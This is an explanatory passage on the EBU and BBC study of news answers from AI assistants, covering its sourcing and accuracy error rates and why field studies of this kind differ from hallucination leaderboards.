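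The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants and found a significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. At least 6% must have had both problems, since the two figures add up to 51%.

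Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant contributed a quarter of the sample. Gemini models do relatively well on FACTS Grounding, so the 76% figure reflects how the product found and credited its sources more than how well the underlying model summarises a document it is given.

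For the same reason, the 45% figure is not comparable with a leaderboard's hallucination rate. In the BBC's test, ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after they had left. An assistant could make that mistake by faithfully summarising an old article. A detector that compared the answer with the article would accept it, while a journalist would mark it as inaccurate. Conversely, if an answer is true but links to a page that does not support it, the journalist may find it accurate and still mark the sourcing as a significant issue.

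The journalists also judged context and the separation of opinion from fact, so an answer could fail even if every statement in it was true and correctly sourced. They worked for organisations whose content the assistants use, which gave them expertise but also an interest in the outcome. Companies have since replaced the models behind the assistants.

A leaderboard tests every model on the same documents with the same judge, so it can show which models stay closer to the source, but not how often a product finds the wrong document or credits the wrong publisher. Field studies capture those failures, but the journalists cannot tell from a bad answer alone whether the search or the writing caused it. To find out, they would need to save the pages the assistant retrieved and check each answer separately against those pages and against the facts.
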